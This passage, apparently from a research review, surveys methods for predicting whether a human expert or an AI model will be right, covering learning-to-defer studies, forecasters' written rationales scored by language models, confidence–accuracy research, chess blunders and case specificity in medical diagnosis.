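Some of that improvement came from freeing the doctors' time, not from knowing who would be right. With some images given to the algorithm, several doctors could grade each remaining image, and a majority vote is usually more accurate than one opinion. The doctors were the better choice for only about 5% of the images. Dividing the images by the true error rates gave much better results than dividing them by the predicted ones, so more accurate predictions could have helped a lot. The network that predicted human error had learned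 from disagreement between doctors, as in the 2018 study.

Like the language models that rate exam questions, this method estimates how difficult an item is for a group. If doctors as a group have a 25% error rate on an image, one doctor's error rate could be 5% and another's 60%.

### Adapting to a new expert

A system like Mozannar and Sontag's learns about one expert and would need retraining for a new one. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, trained a system on many experts so that it could adapt to a new expert from a small set of that person's decisions. They report that it worked for traffic signs and skin lesions, especially when the experts differed more from one another.

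Training such a system takes a large number of decisions from many experts. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) tried to use far fewer decisions. For each past decision, their network receives the image, the correct label and the expert's label. To predict whether the expert will label a new image correctly, the network gives the most weight to the most relevant past decisions.

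Because the record is small, the network also predicts how the expert would do on images the expert never labelled. If it is at least 95% confident in a prediction, it treats that prediction as a real result and is trained to give the same one for a heavily distorted copy of the image. The network then fills in the missing results for every expert, and a deferral system like that of Tailor and colleagues is trained on the complete set.

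Ramgolam and colleagues tried between 2 and 250 decisions per class of image, which for ten classes means 20 to 2,500 decisions per expert. They tested the system with ten experts, five of whom had played no part in the first stage of training. At that point the system saw 50 past decisions from each expert. These are the results when training used 100 decisions per expert, or 86 for traffic signs:

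| Images | Classifier alone | Experts alone | Deferral, same rule for all experts | Deferral adapted to each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 76.3% | 82.0% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 90.4% | 82.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 74.8% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% |

Most of the improvement came from deferring to experts, even without adapting to each one. On everyday objects, a system that treated all experts alike gained 9.5 percentage points over the classifier, and adapting to the individual expert added another 3.3 points.

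Ramgolam and colleagues also deliberately used a small, weak classifier, because modern networks label these images almost perfectly and would have left little for the experts to do. With experts who were reliable on only two of the ten classes, the adapted system did worse than the classifier alone, by 0.9 or 3.6 points depending on the version. A system that followed the decision rule exactly could never do worse than the classifier, because it would stop deferring.

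### Experts who come and go

Hospital staff work in shifts, and a system may have to learn about them while in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. At each step, the method is given the list of available experts and either chooses a label itself or defers to one of them. It then receives feedback only on whether that choice was right.

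Dang and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight. Under their assumptions, the regret after T cases grows no faster than T to the power of 2/3. The bound on the average regret per case therefore shrinks slowly, and halving it takes eight times as many cases.

A test of the method used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts whose availability and knowledge changed over time. The system mostly consulted experts who were right, and its accuracy rose during the test. It collected labelled decisions as it ran, so the number per expert was not fixed.

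To keep learning about every option, the system sometimes has to choose at random. It did so for half of the first 400 articles and gradually less often afterwards. The published formula implies about 6,000 random choices over the whole test. More than half of these would have been random labels, because the system was choosing among four labels and at most three experts. A random label does little harm when sorting news articles, but no hospital would give patients random diagnoses to find out how good its physicians are.

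### Experts whose skill drifts

A person's reliability can also change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In CIFAR-10H, a collection of people's labels for everyday images, they found nine people who passed the attention checks but became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session.

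They solve this by making the deferral decision depend on time. In one version, the network has a separate "defer" score for each position in a session. In the other, a recurrent network carries a summary forward from one case to the next and also receives as input whether the expert's most recent observed answer was right.

Mou and colleagues simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three CIFAR-10H annotators, each of whom had labelled 200 images. They trained on about 45,000 simulated decisions per annotator. Ordinary deferral, which ignores time, was 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% accurate for the three, while the recurrent version was 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% accurate.

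They then replayed the annotators' 200 real answers in their original order. The recurrent version beat ordinary deferral by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain could be due to chance. This is some of the best evidence in the field from real people. But the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers, so the replay doesn't show how well the system would predict the same person's next session.

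Most of the gain came from the typical pattern over time. Withholding all information about whether the expert's answers were right lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, but that information became more useful when the expert departed from the pattern.

In the simulations, an expert's chance of being right depended only on the position in the session, not on the image. The system therefore learned when to trust an expert, but the simulated experts had no strengths in particular kinds of case for it to learn. Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist's working week, based on a study of fatigue among residents. The average AUROC for 14 findings on chest X-rays rose from 0.792 to 0.836, but the researchers had exaggerated the drift in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart.

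### Synthetic experts

Ramgolam and colleagues' ten experts were synthetic. Each was always right about eight of the ten classes of image and always wrong about the other two. For traffic signs, each was right about 34 of the 43 classes. Dang and colleagues' experts were always right about two of the four news categories and guessed at random in the others. *DeferredSeg* (2026) applies learning to defer to the task of outlining structures in medical images. It also uses synthetic experts, with a set accuracy for each region, alongside outlines that real clinicians drew.

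Simulating experts is reasonable because real experts' time is expensive, and a researcher who sets the experts' strengths can check whether the method finds them. But in these experiments, the strengths are set to follow the same categories the classifier uses. The results confirm that a method designed to find such strengths can do so, but they don't test whether a real physician has strengths of this kind, which is what somebody asking about that physician wants to know.

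Synthetic experts are also much easier to learn about than real people. If an expert is always right or always wrong about each class of image, one decision per class is enough to tell which, so ten decisions can cover ten classes. A real person might be right 90% of the time on one class and 70% on another. With five decisions on each class (50 across ten classes), the weaker class will look at least as good as the stronger one about a third of the time. With 30 decisions on each, this would happen only about 3% of the time, but ten classes would require 300 marked decisions from one person.

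Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting set in which the expert is consistently right or consistently wrong about each type of image. Real experts often aren't that consistent. In a study of tuberculosis diagnosis that Raghu and colleagues (2018) cite, radiologists disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of the time.

### A test with real radiologists

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learning to defer on real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. They say that simulated readers are still the standard in the field. Up to ten radiologists judged each image, both with and without help from an AI model. The experiment used the 14 findings for which the AI model also gave an answer.

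Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists' readings into a single "meta-expert" because different radiologists had read different images, and a separate system for each would have had very little data. Pooling was probably unavoidable, but it removed the differences between individuals, so the test could only show whether a system can learn the strengths of radiologists in general.

With the usual method, choosing case by case between the AI model and the pooled radiologists was no more accurate than using the AI model alone. Both approaches were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the pooled radiologists. Sun and colleagues think the dataset was too small for the system to learn anything useful.

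They had more success after adding a third option, passing the case to the radiologists together with the AI model's answer. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, compared with 92.3% when the radiologists had AI help on every case. The system did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as "fracture", which meant it could only pick one option for each finding and use it on every image. In the two other datasets, which Sun and colleagues set up to resemble this one, the accuracy of radiologists with AI help was usually between that of the AI model and that of radiologists without help. If the same was true here, adding the third option should have helped little, since choosing between the other two had gained nothing. The 97.5% is surprisingly high and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

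The usual method did better on those other two datasets, which were larger, beating the best single option by 4.0 points on one and 1.3 on the other. The human readings were real there too, but Sun and colleagues had simulated the AI model by adding errors at a different rate for each finding. A deferral system could therefore gain just by learning where the simulated model was weak. The best version on the dataset with the larger gain used only that model's output.

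### Questions without fixed labels

Physicians usually write a diagnosis in their own words, which is harder to handle than a choice from a fixed list. A program can check a choice from a list by comparing it with the correct label, but someone has to judge a written diagnosis, as two physicians did in the Boston emergency study. A classifier also gives a probability for each label on a fixed list, whereas a written diagnosis could name any of thousands of conditions, in many different wordings.

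The decision rule doesn't require a list of possible answers. Mao and colleagues describe a two-stage version of learning to defer, in which the classifier is already trained and the system only learns whom to choose. This version needs a penalty for each choice on each past case, which could come from a grader's verdict on a written answer. The system would then compare the expert's chance of a good verdict with the AI model's.

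The experiments with text don't test this. Dang and colleagues used news articles with four possible labels. Mou and colleagues used about 25,000 tweets with three labels (hate speech, merely offensive, or neither), and their method improved accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points. Both studies simulated their experts, and in the tweet study an expert's chance of being right didn't depend on what the tweet said.

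The closest evidence from real people is still the research on students' answer histories, where a language model given the text of the questions predicted answers to new questions as well as to familiar ones. To try something similar with a physician, a hospital might need several hundred of that physician's written diagnoses and a reliable judgment of whether each was correct.

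## The case for judging reliability from the reasoning a person writes

A model can judge a person's written explanation without any record of their past answers. Because the explanation concerns the answer in question, it can also help the model distinguish between people with identical records. Suppose two medical candidates with the same record answer the copper contraceptive question. One chooses Wilson disease and explains that copper builds up in the body. The other chooses the blood clot and explains that contraceptives raise the risk of clots, which is true of the combined pill but not of a copper device.

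A reader who knows the medicine will spot that mistake. When nobody knows the right answer, the reader has to rely on general signs of good or bad reasoning, such as whether the writer considered evidence against the conclusion. Most research on these signs uses forecasts, because forecasters give a probability and their reasons before the event, and researchers can later check the probability against what happened.

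### Signs of skill in forecasters' language

Zong, Ritter and Hovy made an early attempt in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020). They collected 55,099 forecasts with explanations from 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. After ranking the people by accuracy, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each had chosen, they trained programs to tell the best forecasters from the worst by their explanations alone. With 500 people in each group, the better programs were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 1,000 in each group, which brings in most of the middling forecasters, this fell to about 65%.

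The better forecasters wrote longer explanations, quoted outside sources more often and referred more to past events. The weaker ones more often used phrases such as "will continue to" and "there will be".

Zong and colleagues also tried to predict a person's skill from only their first explanation. Of the 50 people their best program ranked highest, 70% were in the better half of forecasters. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast, which can't be done until the outcome is known, gave 64%, a difference of only three people.

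To test whether an explanation also carries information about the answer itself, one study took company earnings forecasts by 19 financial analysts and compared each forecast with others by the same analyst. Programs that used the full text could tell the most accurate forecasts from the least accurate 59% to 71% of the time.

Better forecasters on Good Judgment Open made more uncertain statements than weaker ones, but an analyst's forecast tended to be more accurate when the note with it contained fewer uncertain statements. Perhaps careful people hedge more in general, and everyone hedges more when they are less sure. In that case, a model that learned to associate hedging with accuracy by comparing people would misjudge which of one person's answers are more reliable. Among the 19 analysts, those who hedged more did have somewhat smaller errors (a rank correlation of −0.24), but 19 people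 are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

### Scoring sixty patterns of reasoning

Later researchers looked for habits of reasoning as well as words. The most informative of the older measures, from Karvetski (2022), is whether a forecaster compares the event with similar past events. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) extended this approach to sixty patterns, using a language model to find them.

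They took their data from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They kept the first rationale that each person gave on each of 368 yes-or-no questions, if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 forecasts, each paired with a rationale. The median rationale was 35 words long.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each rationale for every pattern, giving 0 for no evidence of the pattern, 1 for some evidence and 2 for clear evidence. One pattern, "statistical reasoning", covers the use of past cases or data, and another, "simplification bias", covers reducing a complex situation to a simple one. The researchers had already recorded whether they expected each pattern to go with better or worse forecasts.

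For example, on 20 December 2013 a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January. The rationale was that time was running out and that North Korea's leader had not signaled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. The pattern called "timing" covers rationales that take the deadline into account, as this one does. GPT-4o's input also included the question, the rules for settling it and the 2% forecast.

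Karvetski and colleagues combined the patterns into one score using LASSO, a form of regression that gives each pattern a weight and sets the weight to zero if the pattern adds little. They dropped ten patterns that almost never appeared, and 19 of the other 50 had a nonzero weight in the score for single forecasts. A rationale that matched the stated probability got the largest positive weight, and extreme confidence got the largest negative weight. The researchers tested this score on questions they had not used to fit its weights.

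### Comparing a forecast with the crowd

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.2² = 0.04.

Some questions are easier than others, so Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the local crowd median, the middle value of the latest 11 forecasts by different people. Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 20% chance and the crowd median was 40%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.04 and the crowd's is 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.12. If the event happens, the forecaster scores 0.64 and the crowd 0.36, so the forecaster loses by 0.28.

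If 20% was the right probability, the forecaster will beat the crowd by 0.12 four times in five and lose by 0.28 once in five, for an average advantage of 0.04. On a single question, luck typically moves the result by about 0.16 (the standard deviation), four times the advantage. Over 25 independent questions like this one, luck moves the average result by only about 0.03.

This explains much of the difference between the two columns of correlations with accuracy:

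| | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's score | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text-analysis methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Language model's score, independent dataset | 0.16 | 0.46 |

For the second column, the researchers averaged each person's pattern scores and accuracy over many questions. Averaging removes most of the luck, but it also removes anything specific to one answer. The 0.51 therefore measures how well the rationales identify good forecasters, and only the 0.19 concerns the reliability of a single answer.

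GPT-4o's training data probably covered the events of 2011 to 2015, so information about the outcomes could have raised its ratings of some rationales. The independent dataset avoids this problem because its 42,809 rationales were for questions settled in summer 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Karvetski and colleagues applied the old weights to this dataset without refitting them, and the correlations fell only slightly.

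Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results on the tournament data, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.54. Small changes to the prompt made little difference to the scores, but having GPT-4o score one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together changed them a lot. It then found clear evidence in 497 of 500 rationales that the explanation did not match the forecast.

### This explanation or the person's record

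The tournament ran for four seasons, so Karvetski and colleagues could also compare the rationale score with what else was known about each forecaster. They fitted the weights on one season and tested them on the next. These are the average correlations with accuracy:

| What the prediction used | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score of this rationale | 0.16 | – |
| Forecaster's average rationale score | 0.11 | 0.55 |
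| Forecaster's accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of the forecaster's updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Length of the rationale or rationales | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The first column is the best direct evidence for judging an answer by its explanation. A rationale's own score predicted the accuracy of that forecast better than the forecaster's average score did. It also predicted accuracy slightly better than the forecaster's record did (a correlation of 0.16 versus 0.13), and this held in all three pairs of seasons. Someone who has both the rationale's score and the record would want to use both, because combining them would give a correlation of about 0.21 if they were unrelated to each other.

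The record was clearly better for choosing a forecaster. This fits other evidence that forecasting skill is stable. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) summarizes that evidence. The 0.55 also doesn't reflect the text alone, because that version of the score included the number of questions a person had attempted, and the accuracy measure rewarded good forecasters for attempting more.

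The score was better at finding weak forecasts than excellent ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the lowest group was less accurate than the crowd by an average of 0.13 and the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy rose by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Among forecasters, accuracy kept rising further up the scale, but the largest gain was again at the bottom. A hospital could use a similar score to choose which diagnoses need a second opinion, but it would be little help in choosing between two well-argued diagnoses.

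### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness. Across 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average rating correlated at 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the language model's score.

The raters gave higher ratings to longer explanations (the correlation between rating and the square root of the word count was 0.62), although length had almost nothing to do with the accuracy of a single forecast. They also gave higher ratings to explanations that contained facts, which were associated with accuracy, but they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign in the data. The raters didn't agree much with each other either, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two raters.

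The comparison isn't quite fair to the raters. GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability and they did not, so they couldn't check whether it matched the explanation, and that match carried the most weight in the model's score. The study doesn't report how well the probability alone would have done. It also asked the raters about usefulness and the use of a training checklist, and a useful rationale can accompany a poor forecast.

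In the independent dataset, people rated how helpful rationales were for updating their own forecasts. Their ratings did slightly better than the language model's on single forecasts (0.19 compared with 0.16), but the model was better at identifying good forecasters (0.46 compared with 0.33). So it isn't clear that a language model judges a single explanation better than a few human readers would, though it is much cheaper, at less than a cent per rationale.

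### How useful a correlation of 0.19 is

The obvious objection is that a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. If scores and accuracy both followed a bell curve, the score would put two random forecasts in the right order about 56% of the time. Luck limits how well any method could do here, but knowing this doesn't help someone decide whether to trust one answer.

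A measure that correlates only weakly with accuracy can still be informative about a few answers. *The relationship between confidence and accuracy* recounts that, from the 1980s onward, eyewitness researchers found low correlations between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy, and concluded that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Juslin, Olsson and Winman then showed that confident witnesses could be right much more often than unconfident ones even when the correlation was low.

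A measure can be useful even if it correlates only weakly with accuracy. Suppose that people give 200 answers. They are 50% sure of 10 answers and get 5 right, 75% sure of 180 and get 135 right, and completely sure of 10 and get all 10 right. Their confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its correlation with accuracy is only 0.18, because 90% of the answers have the same confidence. The rationale score may also be useful despite a weak correlation, since it is mostly informative about the weakest forecasts. But it predicts how a forecast will do against the crowd, so turning it into a probability that a diagnosis is correct would take further work.

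### Writing to please the scorer

The tournament's forecasters didn't know that a language model would later score their reasoning. Forecasters who knew this could replace "will certainly" with "will probably" and mention the deadline without changing their answer.

An experiment within the tournament shows that people can learn some of the patterns without becoming more accurate. The organizers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who received this training with 199 who didn't. The trained group used more statistical reasoning and more facts, but the two groups were almost equally accurate.

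This is weaker evidence of a loophole than it seems, because the five patterns that training clearly increased have little or no weight in the combined score. The training may therefore not have raised the score much. Nobody has yet tested what happens when people try to raise it.

Even an honest explanation may not describe how the person reached the answer. Experts often recognize something without being able to say how, and people can invent reasons afterwards.

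### Medicine and law

Forecasters mostly weigh public evidence about uncertain events, so good habits of reasoning may matter more for them than for a physician who lacks one crucial fact. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians spent about as long on the cases they got wrong as on those they got right, and looked at about as many technical findings. The researchers concluded that the errors probably had more to do with knowledge than with reasoning. A physician who has never learned about Wilson disease could write a balanced, careful explanation of a case and still misdiagnose it.

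The evidence from law is about witnesses, who report memories rather than argue for a conclusion. *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners* found that witnesses spoke faster, louder and with fewer pauses when their statements were correct. Listeners could tell correct statements from incorrect ones only slightly better than chance, and those who understood the language did about as well as those who didn't. Understanding the words seems to have helped these listeners little, though a language model might get more from them.

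### How sure people say they are

The simplest thing a person can add to an answer is how sure they are. *The semantic structure of accuracy in eyewitness testimony* describes considerable evidence that eyewitnesses' high confidence is associated with correct answers. But Nguyen, Abed and Pezdek (2018), in *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy*, found that confidence indicated accuracy when witnesses stated it after choosing someone from a lineup, but not when they predicted beforehand how well they would do.

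Confidence reported after a choice can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, high confidence did not predict accuracy among children and adults who had watched an event for different lengths of time, possibly because people don't allow enough for a poor view. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* points out that other influences can raise a witness's confidence without improving the memory.

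Results are mixed on whether clinicians' confidence tracks their accuracy. The physicians in the endocrinology study were highly confident in both their correct and incorrect diagnoses. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students were less confident about the kinds of eardrum they got wrong more often. The most experienced group was also the most accurate and the most confident.

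Two dental studies suggest that confidence is partly a habit. In *Periodontal precision*, dentists and students diagnosed gum disease, and the correlation between a person's average confidence and average accuracy was 0.36. It was 0.37 for specialists and 0.16 for undergraduates, though the undergraduates' correlation could be due to chance. Each person's confidence varied little from case to case, so it was more useful for predicting who was likely to be right than which of their answers were right.

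*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* shows that confidence can fall much less than accuracy when a case is harder. On the easiest of seven cases, 70% of participants were right and their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On the hardest, 35% were right and average confidence was 6.3. People who were confident on one case also tended to be confident on the others, with correlations of about 0.7 or higher.

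If confidence is partly a habit, whether someone is more or less sure than usual may be more informative than how sure they are. The earnings forecasts support this, since an analyst's less hedged notes tended to be more accurate than their other notes. To make this comparison, a model would need some of the person's earlier answers, but it wouldn't need to know whether they were correct.

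## How much of human error depends on the person and how much on the question

Whether a physician's record is worth collecting depends on why physicians get cases wrong. If some cases are hard for nearly everyone, a model needs almost nothing beyond an estimate of average difficulty. If each physician fails on different cases, only data about that physician can help. If the same physician would get a case right on Monday and wrong on Thursday for no particular reason, no data can predict the answer. People who prefer to estimate reliability from the question and people who prefer to estimate it from data about the person disagree mainly about how much error each cause produces.

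### Four sources of variation

Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, splits the variation in a grid of answers into parts with different causes. Four of them matter here:

| Source | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Some people are right more often than others across all questions | A professor diagnoses more eardrums correctly than a junior resident |
| Question | Some questions are harder than others for everybody | Many candidates don't know that Wilson disease rules out a copper contraceptive |
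| Pairing | One person reliably does better or worse on one question than their ability and its difficulty would suggest | A liver specialist finds the copper question easy |
| Occasion | The same person would answer the same question differently at another time | A tired radiologist overlooks a fracture they would normally see |

A person's score can also depend on the grader. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) discusses an army test in which soldiers load, unload and clean a revolver, and a soldier's score may vary with which grader is watching.

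Statisticians express each part as a share of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If right answers count as 1, wrong answers count as 0, and half the answers are right, the variance is 0.25.

Suppose two people with abilities of +0.5 and −0.5 answer an easy item with a difficulty of −1.5 and a hard one with a difficulty of +1.5. The Rasch model gives these chances of a right answer:

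| | Easy item | Hard item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability +0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Ability −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The two people's averages are about 0.075 above and below the overall 0.50. Squaring this gives 0.0056, so differences between people account for about 2% of the total variance of 0.25. The two items' averages are about 0.306 above and below 0.50, which gives 0.0936, so differences between items account for about 37%. Adding a person's difference and an item's difference to 0.50 reproduces all four probabilities, so the specific pairing of person and item adds no variance. The remaining 60% is chance, because someone with a 0.73 chance of being right is still wrong 27% of the time.

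Better data could not reduce that 60%, because we already know every probability exactly. A large unexplained share is therefore normal for right-or-wrong answers and doesn't show that a model leaves out something about the people.

The person's 2% is also more important than it sounds. On the easy item, the weaker person is wrong 27% of the time and the stronger one 12%, a difference that would matter a lot to a patient.

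The shares of variance also depend on which people and questions are in the grid. If the two abilities were +2 and −2, the person would account for about 35% of the variance and the question for 12%. In the constructed example where two people can do only algebra and two can do only geometry, all of the variation comes from the pairing of person and question, as long as people would give the same answers if asked again.

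### Why the same person has to answer twice

Suppose 100 physicians each diagnose the same case and 50 get it right. Perhaps 50 know the disease and would always get the case right, while the other 50 never would. Or perhaps every physician has a 50% chance of getting it right. Both situations can produce the same results, but data about a particular physician could be very useful for predicting whether they get the case right in the first and would be useless in the second.

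Suppose 50 of 100 physicians diagnose a case correctly. We could give them the same case again to find out whether half of them know the disease or each has a 50% chance of being right. All 100 would get the same result as before if half know the disease, but only about 50 would if each has a 50% chance. If 75 did, half of the variation would be stable. Some of the stable part might be general ability, which we could measure with other cases, and the rest would be specific to the pairing of physician and case.

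*Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) describes "the problem of one", which arises when a test uses only one condition of something, such as one essay prompt or one occasion. The effect of that condition is mixed up with other effects, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. For example, two raters may agree closely about students' essays on a single prompt. Repeating the test with different students and another single prompt doesn't show whether a student who wrote well on one prompt would write well on the other. The remedy is to have some people respond to at least two prompts, and Brennan says even a small extra study of this kind can help.

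In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, a study of school science tests, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) had 186 fifth- and sixth-grade students test how well paper towels absorb water, work out what was inside an electrical box, and find out which conditions sow bugs prefer. The students' results varied a lot from task to task, and the researchers attributed most of the measurement error to the choice of tasks.

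In 1997, Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel pointed out that students usually do each task only once, so some of the variation between tasks could come from the occasion. A reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, found that both the occasion and the pairing of student and task contributed to this large variation.

People asked the same question twice may remember their first answer or look up the right one in between. This is probably easier to avoid with X-rays or biopsy slides, which specialists see by the thousand, than with a memorable patient.

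### Chess positions with a known right answer

Chess is unusually well suited to testing how much of human error depends on the question, because computers have solved positions with few pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used positions with at most six pieces, for which a database gives the result if both sides play perfectly. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by some of the world's strongest players in international tournaments.

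The main measure of difficulty was blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 15 of a player's 20 legal moves are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.75, and someone choosing at random would blunder 75% of the time.

Real players do much better than that. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple rule roughly fits the data, in which a player is c times more likely to choose any particular sound move than any particular blunder:

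blunder rate = blunder potential / (c − (c − 1) × blunder potential)

A c of about 15 fit the amateurs best. In the example, the five sound moves then have a weight of 15 each and the 15 blunders a weight of 1 each, so the blunder rate is 15/90, or 17%. For the tournament players, c was about 100, which gives 15/515, or 3%.

The researchers then trained a program to predict whether an amateur would blunder. They used 600,000 decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

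| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time left on the player's clock | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All difficulty features | 75% |
| Difficulty features, ratings and time | 75% |

The other difficulty features counted the sound moves and blunders available in the position and on the opponent's next turn. Once the program had these features, ratings and time added nothing. For the tournament players, difficulty features alone gave 77%.

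The amateurs differed widely in skill, but the position affected their blunder rate more. A player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200, yet raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than lowering the rating from 1800 to 1200 did. Weak players with 5 to 8 seconds left also blundered less often at a blunder potential of 0.4 than strong players with 42 to 58 seconds left did at 0.8.

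Chess players were worse than the program at predicting blunders. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions with the players' ratings and remaining time, and had to say in which one White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program. The program had a big advantage, though, because it had exact data on which of the available moves were blunders. Nobody can list every possible diagnosis for a new patient and mark the wrong ones, so a medical version of blunder potential would have to be an estimate.

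The measured effect of skill depends heavily on whether positions are analyzed together or one at a time. Across all positions, differences in difficulty hid much of the effect. Within individual positions, for 25 that had each produced more than 500 blunders, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, and adding the time left raised this to 63%. Deciding whether to trust a physician about a particular patient is like analyzing a single position, because the case is the same whoever diagnoses it.

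In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and in others rating made no difference. The stronger players' errors don't seem to have been deliberate gambles. In the examples that Anderson and colleagues show, the player could force a win and could not do worse than draw, so giving up the win had no benefit. The Rasch model can't reproduce this pattern, because it assumes that higher ability always means a higher chance of success. If medicine has cases in which more experienced physicians err more often, perhaps because they recognize a familiar pattern too quickly, an estimator that always favors the more experienced physician would favor the less reliable one in those cases.

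We can't tell from the study how much the pairing of person and question matters, because it measured each player's skill with a single rating. A player who is good at rook endings and poor at pawn endings can have the same rating as one with the opposite strengths.

### Case specificity in medicine

Medical educators have studied the pairing of person and question for decades under the name "case specificity". In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced clinicians and students diagnose the same patient complaints. According to the review *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), the clinicians and students worked in much the same way. They formed several hypotheses within minutes and then gathered information to test them, but the experienced clinicians' early hypotheses were better.

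But a physician's success on one problem only weakly predicted success on another. Correlations between problems were typically 0.1 to 0.3, which Arthur Elstein of the Michigan State group called content specificity. The usual explanation was that each problem requires different knowledge, which a physician might have for one problem and lack for the next. If so, a single ability score leaves out much of what determines whether a physician will get a given problem right.

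But low correlations don't prove this, because chance also produces them. Suppose half of a group has an ability of +1, the other half has −1, and everyone answers two items of difficulty 0. Under the Rasch model, nobody is unusually good at particular items, yet the two results correlate at only 0.21. Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, ask whether the phenomenon is real or an artifact of measurement. They point out that repeated measurements of a person's thumb give nearly the same length, whereas tests of clinical skill are much less precise.

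An earlier experiment suggests that chance plays a large part. In *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving*, Norman, Tugwell and colleagues (1985) gave residents and students simulated patients and varied how similar the problems were. For three of the four scores, results on two presentations of the same problem did not agree well, as they should have if missing knowledge explained the low correlations. None of the scores was related to performance on a multiple-choice test about the same diagnoses. The scores rated problem-solving, so they may have been noisier than a record of who got the diagnosis right.

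The largest study, *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006), used exams that 6,342 graduating medical students took in Canada. Each exam had about 35 written cases, each with one or more questions. The study separated two kinds of inconsistency. A student might do unusually well on all the questions about one patient, or on one question about a patient but not on the next. The variance was 0.0195 for the first kind and 0.1106 for the second, and about 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions within the same case.

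"Case specificity" is a misleading name, because most of the inconsistency was between questions about the same patient. A student who knew which test to order might not know which drug to give. So when a model predicts a physician's reliability from their record, past cases of the same disease may be less informative than they seem, unless they required the same kind of decision.

In this study, "error variance" means inconsistency within a student's performance, after accounting for some questions being harder for everyone. It includes both chance and the student's particular gaps, because the analysis had no repeated answers that could separate the two. Differences in students' overall ability were the smallest part of the variance.

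A mock exam for Korean nursing students produced similar results. *Item development process and analysis of 50 case-based items* attributes 0.98% of the variation to students' ability, 25.70% to the difficulty of the items and 73.31% to everything else. This means that students' true averages typically differed by about 5 percentage points. Students at the same stage of training are alike in ability, so ability would probably account for more of the variation in a group that included nurses with twenty years' experience. The exam was also unfamiliar and some of its questions were poorly written, which may have increased the unexplained share.

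### Physicians grading answers from AI models

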